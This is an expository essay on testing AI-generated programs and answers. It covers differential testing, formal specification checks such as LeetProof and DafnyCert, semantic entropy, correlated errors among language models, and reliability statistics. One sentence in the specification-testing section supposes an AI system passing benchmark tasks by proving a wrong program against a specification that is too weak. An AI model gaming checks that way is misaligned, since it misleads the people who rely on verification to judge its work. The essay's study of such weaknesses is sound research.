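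Taking a majority vote among programs that implement the same answer is a direct way to separate bugs from gaps. Suppose the question is what a median function should return for a list of even length, and three programs average the two middle values. If one of them doesn't sort the list, the other two outvote it, and the bug doesn't count as a difference between the answers. If two of them don't sort, their shared bug could make an irrelevant question look important.

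Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark that lists the questions a good agent should ask. Agents could ask at most five questions per task. Averaged over agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45% of CONTRA's questions were on the list, and they covered 38% of the list. The figures for ClarifyGPT were 17% and 28%. Fang and colleagues point out that programs can disagree because of bugs even when the request is clear, so ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions.

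CONTRA still misses most of the listed questions. With GPT-5 mini, running the programs raised the share of asked questions that were on the list from 28% to 36%, but lowered the share of listed questions that were asked from 39% to 35%. These figures measure the questions, not the programs written afterwards. They may also be too harsh, since a sensible question about a gap that isn't on the list counts as unnecessary.

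### Users who answer wrongly

One objection is that users make mistakes or approve whatever they see. The best evidence on this is Fakhoury and colleagues' study of 15 people, which Lahiri also reports. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the original paper lists nine as working in academia. Each participant did three tasks, using a different assistant for each, and had to find the correct program, if there was one, among five suggestions.

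The 84% success rate with TiCoder comes from the version in which people approve or reject a proposed output. When people had to supply the output themselves, the rate was 64%, not significantly better than the 40% without TiCoder. One question was about the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer gave 3. People filling in GuardRails' blank outputs could easily make the same kind of mistake.

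On another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and every participant rejected them, which is some evidence that people don't just approve whatever they see. But the participants knew they were in a study and answered only two questions per task. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed if the proposed answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] had been 3.

A wrong answer makes TiCoder remove every correct program, which limits how many questions are worth asking. In the simulation with GPT-4-32k on MBPP, going from one question to five gained about 2 percentage points. If a real user answered just 2% of questions wrongly, the four extra questions would have an 8% chance of including a wrong answer, so they would probably do more harm than good. The first question gained 14 points, so it would still be well worth asking.

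Choosing better questions may matter more than asking more of them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to prefer questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can probably answer. The model matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate on software engineering tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* suggests comparing targeted questions with asking developers to approve every test, to measure how many errors remain for a given number of interruptions.

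Showing both results side by side, as Mitsui proposes, spares users the calculation and doesn't favour either answer, but Mitsui hasn't measured how well people choose. Users should also be able to skip a question, which Fakhoury and colleagues consider essential, and to answer that either output is fine. TiCoder doesn't let users accept both outputs. Someone who would accept both conventions for the middle value will probably approve 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 10], and TiCoder keeps approved tests for checking later versions. If one of those versions returns 2, it will fail a test that the user never meant as a requirement.

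## Testing a formal specification against the informal one

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its formal specification on every valid input, but somebody had to translate the user's request into that specification. If an AI system wrote the specification, the program and the proof, the verifier (the software that checks the proof) compares the program only with the AI system's reading of the request, so it can't detect a misreading.

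A specification can also leave out most of what the user wanted. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, so a program that always returns 0 also meets it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462.

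This problem is older than AI-written code. Silva and colleagues give the example of IronFleet, a distributed system with a formal proof of correctness. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. When researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, the altered system still passed verification.

### Accepting the right outputs and rejecting the rest

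A formal specification usually has two parts. The precondition P(x) determines which inputs are valid, and the postcondition Q(x, y) determines whether y is an acceptable output for the input x. Let S(x) again be the set of outputs the user would accept. A postcondition captures the request if it passes two checks for every valid input:

acceptance: if y is in S(x), then Q(x, y) is true

rejection: if y is not in S(x), then Q(x, y) is false

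A specification that fails the acceptance check is too strong, so a correct program may be impossible to verify against it. One that fails the rejection check is too weak, so a wrong program can have a valid proof. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) call the two checks soundness and completeness, as Lahiri does.

The postcondition for the middle-value program could be the earlier property that at least half the numbers are no larger than the output and at least half are no smaller. For [1, 2, 3, 10], it accepts every value from 2 to 3. This is too weak if the user wants the average of the two middle numbers, 2.5, because version B could be proved correct and still return 2. Also requiring the output to be a number in the list would exclude values such as 2.9, but it would exclude 2.5 too, making the specification too strong for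 that user.

The precondition can be wrong too. If it allows only lists of odd length, the proof doesn't cover lists of even length, and the program may return anything for them.

### How LeetProof tests a draft specification

Feng and colleagues built both checks into LeetProof, a system that turns a request in ordinary language into a program with a machine-checked proof. It works in Lean, a programming language that can also express and check proofs. Before writing any of the program, LeetProof tests the specification:

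1. A language model writes a draft specification and about ten test cases, each with an input and an expected output. Some of the cases come from the request.
2. Lean checks that the draft is well formed, and a language model reviews it for common mistakes.
3. For each test case, LeetProof checks that the precondition allows the input and that the postcondition accepts the expected output.
4. It then searches for a different output that the postcondition also accepts for that input. It tries random values and small changes to the expected output, such as switching true to false, raising a number slightly, or deleting an item from a list.
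5. If any check fails, the model sees the failing case and revises the specification or the test.

In one example, the task is to decide whether a list is sorted or a rotation of a sorted list, such as [3, 4, 1, 2]. A draft specification required only that the list have this property if the program returns true. For [1, 2, 3], the expected output is true, and the draft accepts it. But the search in step 4 finds that the draft also accepts false, because it sets no condition for when the program returns false. A program that always returned false would meet the specification. The final version requires the program to return true *if and only if* the list has the property.

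The same draft excluded lists with fewer than two numbers, which Feng and colleagues label as too restrictive. Only a test on an empty or one-number list can reveal that mistake, so the test on [1, 2, 3] misses it.

Step 4 assumes that each input has one right output. Suppose a test case for the middle-value program expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 10]. The postcondition also accepts 3, so when the check changes 2.5 to 3, it reports that the specification is too weak. That is correct if the user wants the average, but it is a false alarm if the user would accept either convention. In that case, the model would most likely respond by adding a rule that nobody asked for. Two of the specifications LeetProof produced did contain unrequested restrictions of this kind, such as a rule for breaking ties. A safer approach would be to show the user the extra output and ask whether it is acceptable, as with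 a difference between two programs. The user can answer without reading Lean.

A more serious weakness is that the model writes most of the test cases. If it interprets "middle value" as the number in the middle position, it will probably write both a specification that requires 1 for [3, 1, 2] and a test case with 1 as the expected output, so every check will pass. Even two or three examples from the user would test the model's interpretation better than many more from the model.

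Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications with the human-curated ones in VERINA, a benchmark of programming tasks. An AI prover called Aristotle helped to establish that 150 of 188 were logically equivalent to the benchmark's versions. The team sorted the other 38 by hand:

| Reason for the difference | Specifications |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's specification was defective | 16 |
| The preconditions differed harmlessly | 14 |
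| The task description was ambiguous | 3 |
| LeetProof added a restriction | 2 |
| LeetProof's specification was wrong | 3 |

By this count, 183 of the 188 specifications (97%) were right or at least defensible. Most of this accuracy came from the model that wrote them. Seven flawed specifications passed the model's own review, and random testing caught two of those. The three wrong ones that remained were too strict in unusual cases that none of the tests covered.

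Random testing did much better on specifications that other people had published. Feng and colleagues ran the same checks on the VERINA and CLEVER benchmarks, using the benchmarks' own test cases. These checks and the comparison by Aristotle together found defects in 34 of 350 entries, or about 10%. In 28 entries (8% of the total) the specification was too weak, and most of the others had a postcondition that was wrong in some other way. Random testing alone found 31 of the 34 defective entries. It found 13 of VERINA's 16 defects in nine minutes on a laptop, whereas the comparison by Aristotle took about eight hours.

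The benchmarks' developers have acknowledged 33 of the 34 defects and are still reviewing the last one. An AI system could have passed one of the weak tasks by proving that a wrong program met the formal specification.

### Testing a specification with wrong programs

If a program already meets the specification, a tester can look for weaknesses in the specification without writing any expected outputs. The tester makes mutants of the program and runs the verifier on each one without changing the specification. A mutant that passes is another program that the specification provably allows.

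*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied this method to Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to their code. One of its examples is a program that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires every returned element to be in both lists, but doesn't require the program to return every element that is in both. If the tester deletes the lines that collect the elements, the program always returns an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it. LeetProof's draft had the same gap, with "if" where the request needed "if and only if".

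The MutDafny team ran its tool on 794 programs, inspected 284 of the surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications. The yield is low partly because equivalent mutants also survive and because several mutants can expose the same weakness.

DafnyCert, the tool by Silva and colleagues, uses differential testing to remove most of this manual work. It runs the original program and each surviving mutant on up to 200 random inputs and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ on an input, the two programs and that input form a "certificate of weakness", which anyone can check by verifying both programs and running them. For the middle-value postcondition, a certificate could consist of version A, version B and the list [1, 2, 3, 10]. Both programs provably meet the specification, so the difference shows that the specification allows both outputs, whereas in ordinary differential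 testing it would suggest that one of the programs is wrong.

DafnyCert can also prove that a specification allows only one output for each input:

for all x, y₁ and y₂: if P(x), Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) are all true, then y₁ = y₂

To check this, it generates a small program that calls the original twice with the same input, and uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. For this proof, Dafny uses only what the specification guarantees about each result, not the original's code. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some valid input.

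DafnyCert automatically produced certificates for 3,570 (91%) of 3,910 small programs from two benchmarks, and the team produced the remaining certificates with extra work. Of the specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak. That proportion doesn't mean much on its own, because the larger benchmark, VeriEquivBench, includes specifications that are meant to be weak.

Comparing the results with the benchmarks' own labels is more informative. Among VeriEquivBench files that contain a single program, 359 were labeled "strong", but 252 of those (70%) turned out to be weak. A language model had produced these labels as a by-product of writing the specifications, so nobody had really assessed them. The human labels on the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, were much better, but 19 of its 218 specifications were labeled "strong" and were weak.

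In a sample of 491 programs, one very crude kind of mutant exposed 73% of the weak specifications that the full set of mutants could expose, though it made up only 0.6% of the mutants. It replaces the whole program with one that returns a default value, such as 0 or an empty list. It makes sense to check whether such a program would meet the specification before trying anything more elaborate.

According to Amaral and colleagues, a study by Endres and others measured how well specifications reject faulty programs that a language model wrote. Such programs may be closer to the mistakes an AI system would make than programs made faulty by mechanical changes.

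### Using existing software as the reference

When a specification describes existing software, running the software provides the expected outputs. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for a benchmark based on 108 open-source libraries. Its specifications are written in Lean and cover some of each library's main functions, but the libraries are in Python, Rust, C, C++ or Java, which Lean can't verify.

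They therefore ran each library on its own test inputs and recorded the outputs. Lean then checked whether the specification accepted every recorded pair of input and output, which tested whether it was too strong. To test whether it was too weak, they ran mutants of the library on the same inputs and checked whether the specification rejected the changed outputs.

Some of these specifications connect several function calls, like the metamorphic relations used to test programs. For example, in Fabric, a library for running commands on remote computers, looking up a configuration entry after setting it must return the value that was set. If a program sets an entry at two priority levels, a lookup must return the value from the higher level.

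On average, the finished specifications rejected 98.6% of the mutants. This is not fully independent evidence, because the rejection rate was half of the score the team used when revising each specification. The other half was a language model's rating of whether the specification was relevant and non-trivial. The team revised each specification until it scored at least 80%, so one with a perfect rating could have entered the benchmark while rejecting only 60% of its mutants.

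In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) worked with much less tidy requests. They had AI agents write formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects, and for most of the Python tasks in a harder benchmark. The agents wrote each specification after seeing the report, the fix that the developers had accepted, and the tests for it. Each specification had to accept the fixed code and reject the code from before the fix. The old code is an especially good test because it contains the mistake the user complained about, rather than a tool-generated one like a mutant's.

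The team then mutated the fixed code. Across both benchmarks, the Lean specifications rejected 8,613 of 8,637 mutants, or 99.7%.

Even with a good specification, the proof applies directly only to a copy of the fix that an agent wrote in a language the verifier can handle, not to the Python code that users run. Ma and colleagues checked the copies by ordinary differential testing and found no differences from the projects' own code on about 188 million generated inputs. Most of these comparisons were indirect, because a copy in Lean can't run alongside the Python project. An agent first had to translate the copy back into Python, and the comparison tested that translation. Ma and colleagues consider this the weakest part of their guarantee.

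Amazon uses the same arrangement for Cedar, its language for access-control policies, where random tests check the production code against a formal model. The tests are necessary because a proof about the model doesn't carry over to production code that behaves differently.

### What rejecting mutants does not show

A high rejection rate can come from the verifier's limits, because a verifier rejects any program it can't prove correct, even if the program meets the specification. Amaral and colleagues note that a small change to a loop can stop Dafny from proving that the loop finishes, regardless of what the specification requires of the result.

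Silva and colleagues report 324 programs for which DafnyCert calculated a mutation score but couldn't produce a certificate automatically. In 32 of these cases the specification rejected every mutant, yet 21 of those 32 specifications were weak. These programs were unusually difficult, so a perfect score is probably more reliable in general, but it can't replace a certificate.

A surviving mutant doesn't always mean the specification is weak, either. Of the 72 strong specifications among the same 324, 61 had at least one survivor, because some mutants behaved just like the original. Ma and colleagues point out that a mutant may also change something the specification is meant to leave open. They require each specification to reject at least 80% of its mutants, since a 100% threshold would exclude good specifications.

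A specification can also be strict and still require the wrong output. Suppose an AI system writes version C of the middle-value program, which doesn't sort the list, and a specification that requires the number in the middle position of the list as given, or the average of the two central numbers if the length is even. The specification allows only one output for every list, and C provably meets it. Every mutant that changes C's output would fail, and so would version A. By DafnyCert's definition, this is a strong specification. Silva and colleagues found a real case in Dafny-Synthesis, where a specification determined a single output for each input, but that output didn't match the task description.

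Omissions are probably the most common problem. Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications from the problem report and the project's code, without showing it the accepted fix. Other language models then tried to find faults in them. Averaged over three verification languages, 56% of the specifications passed. About 4% failed because they would accept a buggy version of a function they described, while 42.5% failed because they didn't cover everything the report asked for, often describing one function when the fix involved several. Mutating the functions that a specification describes can't reveal the ones it leaves out, so many of these incomplete specifications would have had excellent mutation scores. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judges were language models, but a tenfold gap is unlikely to be an artefact.

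Some requests don't fit this kind of specification. For 22 of the 266 tasks in the harder benchmark, the accepted change didn't affect the values the code computes. Most of these tasks only renamed or moved code.

The omissions seem to explain why writing a specification didn't help the model fix problems. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the 500 tasks on its own, as judged by the benchmark's tests. When it first wrote a specification and verified its fix against it, it resolved 83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verification language. When Ma and colleagues gave it their specifications, the rate rose to 94.0% to 96.2%. Some of this gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%. Part of the rest may come from details missing from the problem reports, because the agents that wrote the specifications had seen the accepted fixes.

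The accepted behaviour can differ greatly from the request, as it did for one report about the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The reporter complained about the first in a series of thresholds and proposed capping the thresholds at 1. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity, and the benchmark's tests require that value. A specification that followed the report would have rejected the accepted fix. Testing that specification against the report wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the report never mentions infinity.

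The benchmark's tests also leave gaps. Ma and colleagues had language models search for inputs that distinguish Claude's unaided fixes from the accepted ones, and counted a fix as wrong if the models found one. This lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. The drop is 26.8 percentage points, or nearly a third of the passing fixes, not 26.8% of them as the paper states. Some of the differences may involve cases that the report left open, where Claude's behaviour would be as acceptable as the developers'.

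Two specifications can pass every check and still require different things. Ma and colleagues wrote four specifications for each task, three in verification languages and one in structured English. One task, from the web framework Django, was to clear an object's identifier after deleting the object from the database. The Python-based specification requires, among other things, that the object stay unchanged if the database refuses the deletion. Another requires only that the program clear the identifier and report the right number of deleted rows, so a program that changed the object after a refused deletion could meet this specification but violate the Python-based one.

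Such disagreements suggest a way to test a specification when there is no reference to compare it with. A tester could have several models each write a specification independently, then search for an input and output that one specification accepts and another rejects. Each pair gives the tester a concrete question to ask the user, such as whether 2 is an acceptable middle value for [1, 2, 3, 10]. Like comparing programs, this would miss any misreading or omission that all the models share.

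## Comparing answers that cannot be run

A tester can compare two programs by running both on a million inputs, but a language model's answer to a question can't be run. The tester can only compare it with other answers to the same question. If the question is what the capital of France is, one answer might be "Paris" and another "It's Paris". These strings differ but mean the same thing, so a person or another model has to judge whether two answers agree.

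Labels and multiple-choice answers are easier to compare. They come from a fixed list, so a computer can check whether two of them match.

### Classifiers that disagree

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) is an early example of differential testing on neural networks, such as those used in self-driving cars and malware detection. Developers usually tested these networks on hand-labelled examples, which often left out rare cases. DeepXplore instead compares several networks trained for the same task.

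DeepXplore also searches for inputs on which the networks differ. A network's output changes gradually with its input, so the system can calculate which small changes to an image would make the networks' outputs differ more, and apply them step by step. It also chooses changes to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate, which is a counterpart to code coverage. The system found thousands of errors in 15 networks trained on five datasets, without hand labelling.

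Testing a classifier is much like testing a program, because the tester can run it on as many inputs as they like. Checking a single written answer is harder.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the meaning of a model's answer changes when it answers the same question repeatedly:

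1. The model answers the question ten times, with only the random seed changing.
2. A judge, usually another language model, sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too.
3. The method calculates the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. In the simplest version, it is the share of the ten answers in that group.

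One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", which is about a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answered G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers say G12C in various wordings, three say G12D, and one says only KRAS. "KRAS G12C" entails "KRAS", but not the other way round, so the last answer forms its own group:

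SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with ten different meanings would score about 2.30. If the tester compared exact wordings instead, ten differently worded answers would score about 2.30 even if they all meant the same thing.

The result depends on how strict the judge is, just as a comparison of programs depends on the tolerance. A judge that counted "KRAS" as agreeing with "KRAS G12C" would lower the score to 0.61. In a real example, a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as just 1998. The judge put these answers in separate groups, so the method wrongly flagged a correct answer.

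Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy is therefore useful but far from reliable, and Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that it does not address answers that are consistently wrong.

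### Mistakes that every sample repeats

If all ten answers wrongly give G12D, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were right. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous sets of answers are wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and the team selected these errors for their lack of it.

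They also found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, repeated sampling may reveal a smaller share of their remaining errors. Valentin and colleagues' results for code fit this pattern, since disagreement revealed far fewer of the faulty tasks for Claude 4 Opus than for Llama 3 8B.

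Questions about common misconceptions are especially hard for the method. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. Wrong answers varied more than right ones on average, but the difference was too small to be much use.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) varied the question as well as the random seed. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in many wordings, with several instructions and temperature settings. For 62% of the questions that a model originally got wrong, at least one of these variations produced the right answer. Varying the question can therefore turn many errors into visible disagreements, although the tester still has to determine which answer is right. The experiment doesn't show how much of this effect came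 from the rewording itself.

For another 36%, the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. Adding an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" reduced this share to 4%, mostly because the model now expressed uncertainty at least once. That is a large effect for one extra sentence, but a user who asks only once may still get a confident wrong answer. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of the confident errors that remained. Semantic entropy wasn't one of the seven, although a similar method that checks samples for consistency was. (Kim, Gal and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary from sample to sample.)

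A second model can reveal some errors that repeated sampling misses. Tan and colleagues report that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

### Mistakes that different models share

Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

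| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong models chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random rate is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The companies have not announced any connection between the models.

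Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after the team controlled for company and architecture. On Helm, the team's regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, showed the same tendency. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

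Part of this pattern may come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two good models will both choose the right option and be marked as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make few real errors.

The 60% figure for Helm counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of errors that a comparison would miss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides numbers from which we can estimate that share for a different task, judging which of two responses is better. Two judges that are both wrong on this task always give the same answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but pairs of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. This means that when one model was wrong, a second was also wrong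 about 60% of the time, and comparing the two would have revealed nothing. The corresponding figure was about 2% for the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment and 15% for the coding agents' programs. The tasks are very different, but agreement between strong models on a choice between two options looks like much weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between programs.

Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this. If the errors of N judges have an average correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate that their average vote carries as much information as

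N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For the three strong models, ρ is 0.56 and the result is 1.4. However many judges the tester adds, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.8. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote.

Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors with each other. Adding five small open models to six strong ones raised the estimated number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But weak models also disagree with right answers, which adds work when somebody has to check every difference.

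### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. The majority answer of all 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

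Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together. That is true for a user who already knows which model is best, but voting would help one who had to pick a model blindly, since the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average model scored only 74.6%. The vote also gave the weakest models, which had accuracies below 60%, as much weight as the strongest.

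Fifteen models guessing independently at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the 98.4% can't support the paper's claim that the models collectively "know" the answer. The 87% is hard to interpret because the paper gives neither a formula nor a rate expected by chance. If it is the share of the models that answered wrongly that chose the most popular wrong option, any question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

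The published counts also show how differential testing would have worked here. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. Suppose a tester checks Gemini's answers by flagging every question on which the 15 models disagree. This would catch at least 24 of Gemini's 29 errors, but it would also flag 181 of its 276 correct answers, so a lawyer would have to review about two thirds of the questions. When all 15 models agreed, the answer was right at least 95% of the time.

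The benchmark also includes 737 questions with written answers, which model judges compared with experts' reference answers. Two automatic scoring methods ranked the 15 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.56. One of the judges rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while a team of human reviewers rated 41.8% useful. Judges like these seem good enough to rank models, but not to decide whether a particular answer is right.

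### Applying the lessons from program testing

Valentin and colleagues' theorem about incoherence also applies to written answers if the question has only one right answer. In the sotorasib example, two randomly drawn answers differ with probability 0.54, so at least 27% of the answers must be wrong. This holds only if the judge groups the answers correctly. If the judge counted the two versions of the television service's launch date as different answers, the theorem would imply that some answers were wrong, although both versions were right.

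A faulty question can also cause differences, as an unclear request for a program can. One of the Colombian questions that nearly every model missed had an option reading "thirty percent (10%)", and others referred to a document the models never received.

Adding different models before taking more samples from one still makes sense, but it probably helps less for multiple-choice answers. A tester can keep searching for an input that separates two faulty programs, but can compare two answers to a question only once. When there are few options, wrong answers may also match by chance. It may therefore help to ask for a name or a number instead of a yes or no, so that wrong answers are less likely to match.

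Some parts of a written answer can be checked without a second model, much as a property can reject a program's output. For example, anyone can look up a legal citation. Manrique and colleagues had a model classify 5,140 citations from the written answers. Only 1.6% referred to laws that don't exist, while 45.2% referred to real laws that didn't support the claim. Checking that a law exists would catch very few of these errors, so somebody has to read the law itself.

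## How much reliability a test run supports

Unlike a written answer, a program will run on as many inputs as the tester has time for. If a million random inputs reveal no failures, the program probably doesn't fail very often, because one that did would almost certainly have failed at least once. The test run supports a specific upper limit on the failure rate, provided that four assumptions hold:

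- the tester draws the inputs from the usage distribution
- the tests are independent of one another
- the program stays the same
- the tester notices every failure

### The limit after n tests without a failure

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that the program is wrong on an input from real use.

1. The program passes one test with probability 1 − p.
2. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
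3. To get a limit with 95% confidence, find the failure rate for which this probability is exactly 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than this, the program would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

| Tests without a failure | Limit with 95% confidence | Limit with 99% confidence |
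|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 4.6 in a million |

Supporting a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples for safety-critical systems.

Passing all 200 acceptance tests in Ron and colleagues' experiment supports only the claim that a program's failure rate is at most 1.5%. The circumcircle mistake affected about 0.04% of inputs, so a tester would need about 7,150 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one failure from it.

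The confidence level describes how often the method works, not how likely a particular program is to be reliable. If a tester runs 2,995 tests on each of 1,000 programs that all fail slightly more than 0.1% of the time, about 50 will pass every test, and the claimed 0.1% limit will be false for all of them. Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95% confidence as a 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, but that reading needs a further assumption about how reliable such programs were likely to be before testing.

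### What a prior adds

A Bayesian calculation expresses this assumption as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing. Each test without a failure then makes high failure rates less probable. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas that combine such a prior with test results and information about the input distribution.

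The simplest prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the rate is above p is then (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. This is almost the same as the earlier formula, so it takes 2,994 tests instead of 2,995 to be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%. The probability that the next test will fail is 1/(n + 2), which is about 1 in 3,000 after 2,994 tests.

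Knowledge about similar programs can change the answer much more. Of the 48 versions that Ron and colleagues accepted, 27 never failed in a million tests and 18 appear to have failed on the same 419 inputs. If we ignore the other three, a program drawn at random from the remaining 45 has a 40% chance of containing the shared fault. If it passes 3,000 random tests, the chance falls to 16%, because a program with the fault would pass them all 28% of the time. After 10,000 tests, the chance falls to 1%.

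The simple limit of 0.1% after 3,000 tests does not rule out this fault, which causes failures less than half that often. The prior adds the knowledge that programs of this kind tend to have the fault. But the prior helps only if the new program resembles the old ones, and a different task will have different typical mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how little testing adds when the target is very high. They measure how long a program runs without failing, instead of counting tests. With a prior that treats all failure rates alike, after t₀ hours without a failure

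P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million. A tester who concludes after 1,000 hours that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million must have thought the chance was nearly that high before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the probability of lasting a million hours is 46% before the test and 50% after it.

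Such a confident prior needs its own evidence, such as the track record of whoever wrote the program. If a development method has met its target on all of n earlier projects, and the tester started with no view about its success rate, the expected chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. An AI model can build a much longer record, but somebody has to establish that each earlier program met the target and that the new task is similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

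### One failure in a billion hours

The software in a passenger aircraft may have to meet a far stricter target than any of these. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That target is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But a tester with no prior evidence would need a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to conclude that the program has an even chance of running another billion hours without failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate meets the target, the tester would need three times as long.

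Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
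| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli say that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system, and that a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

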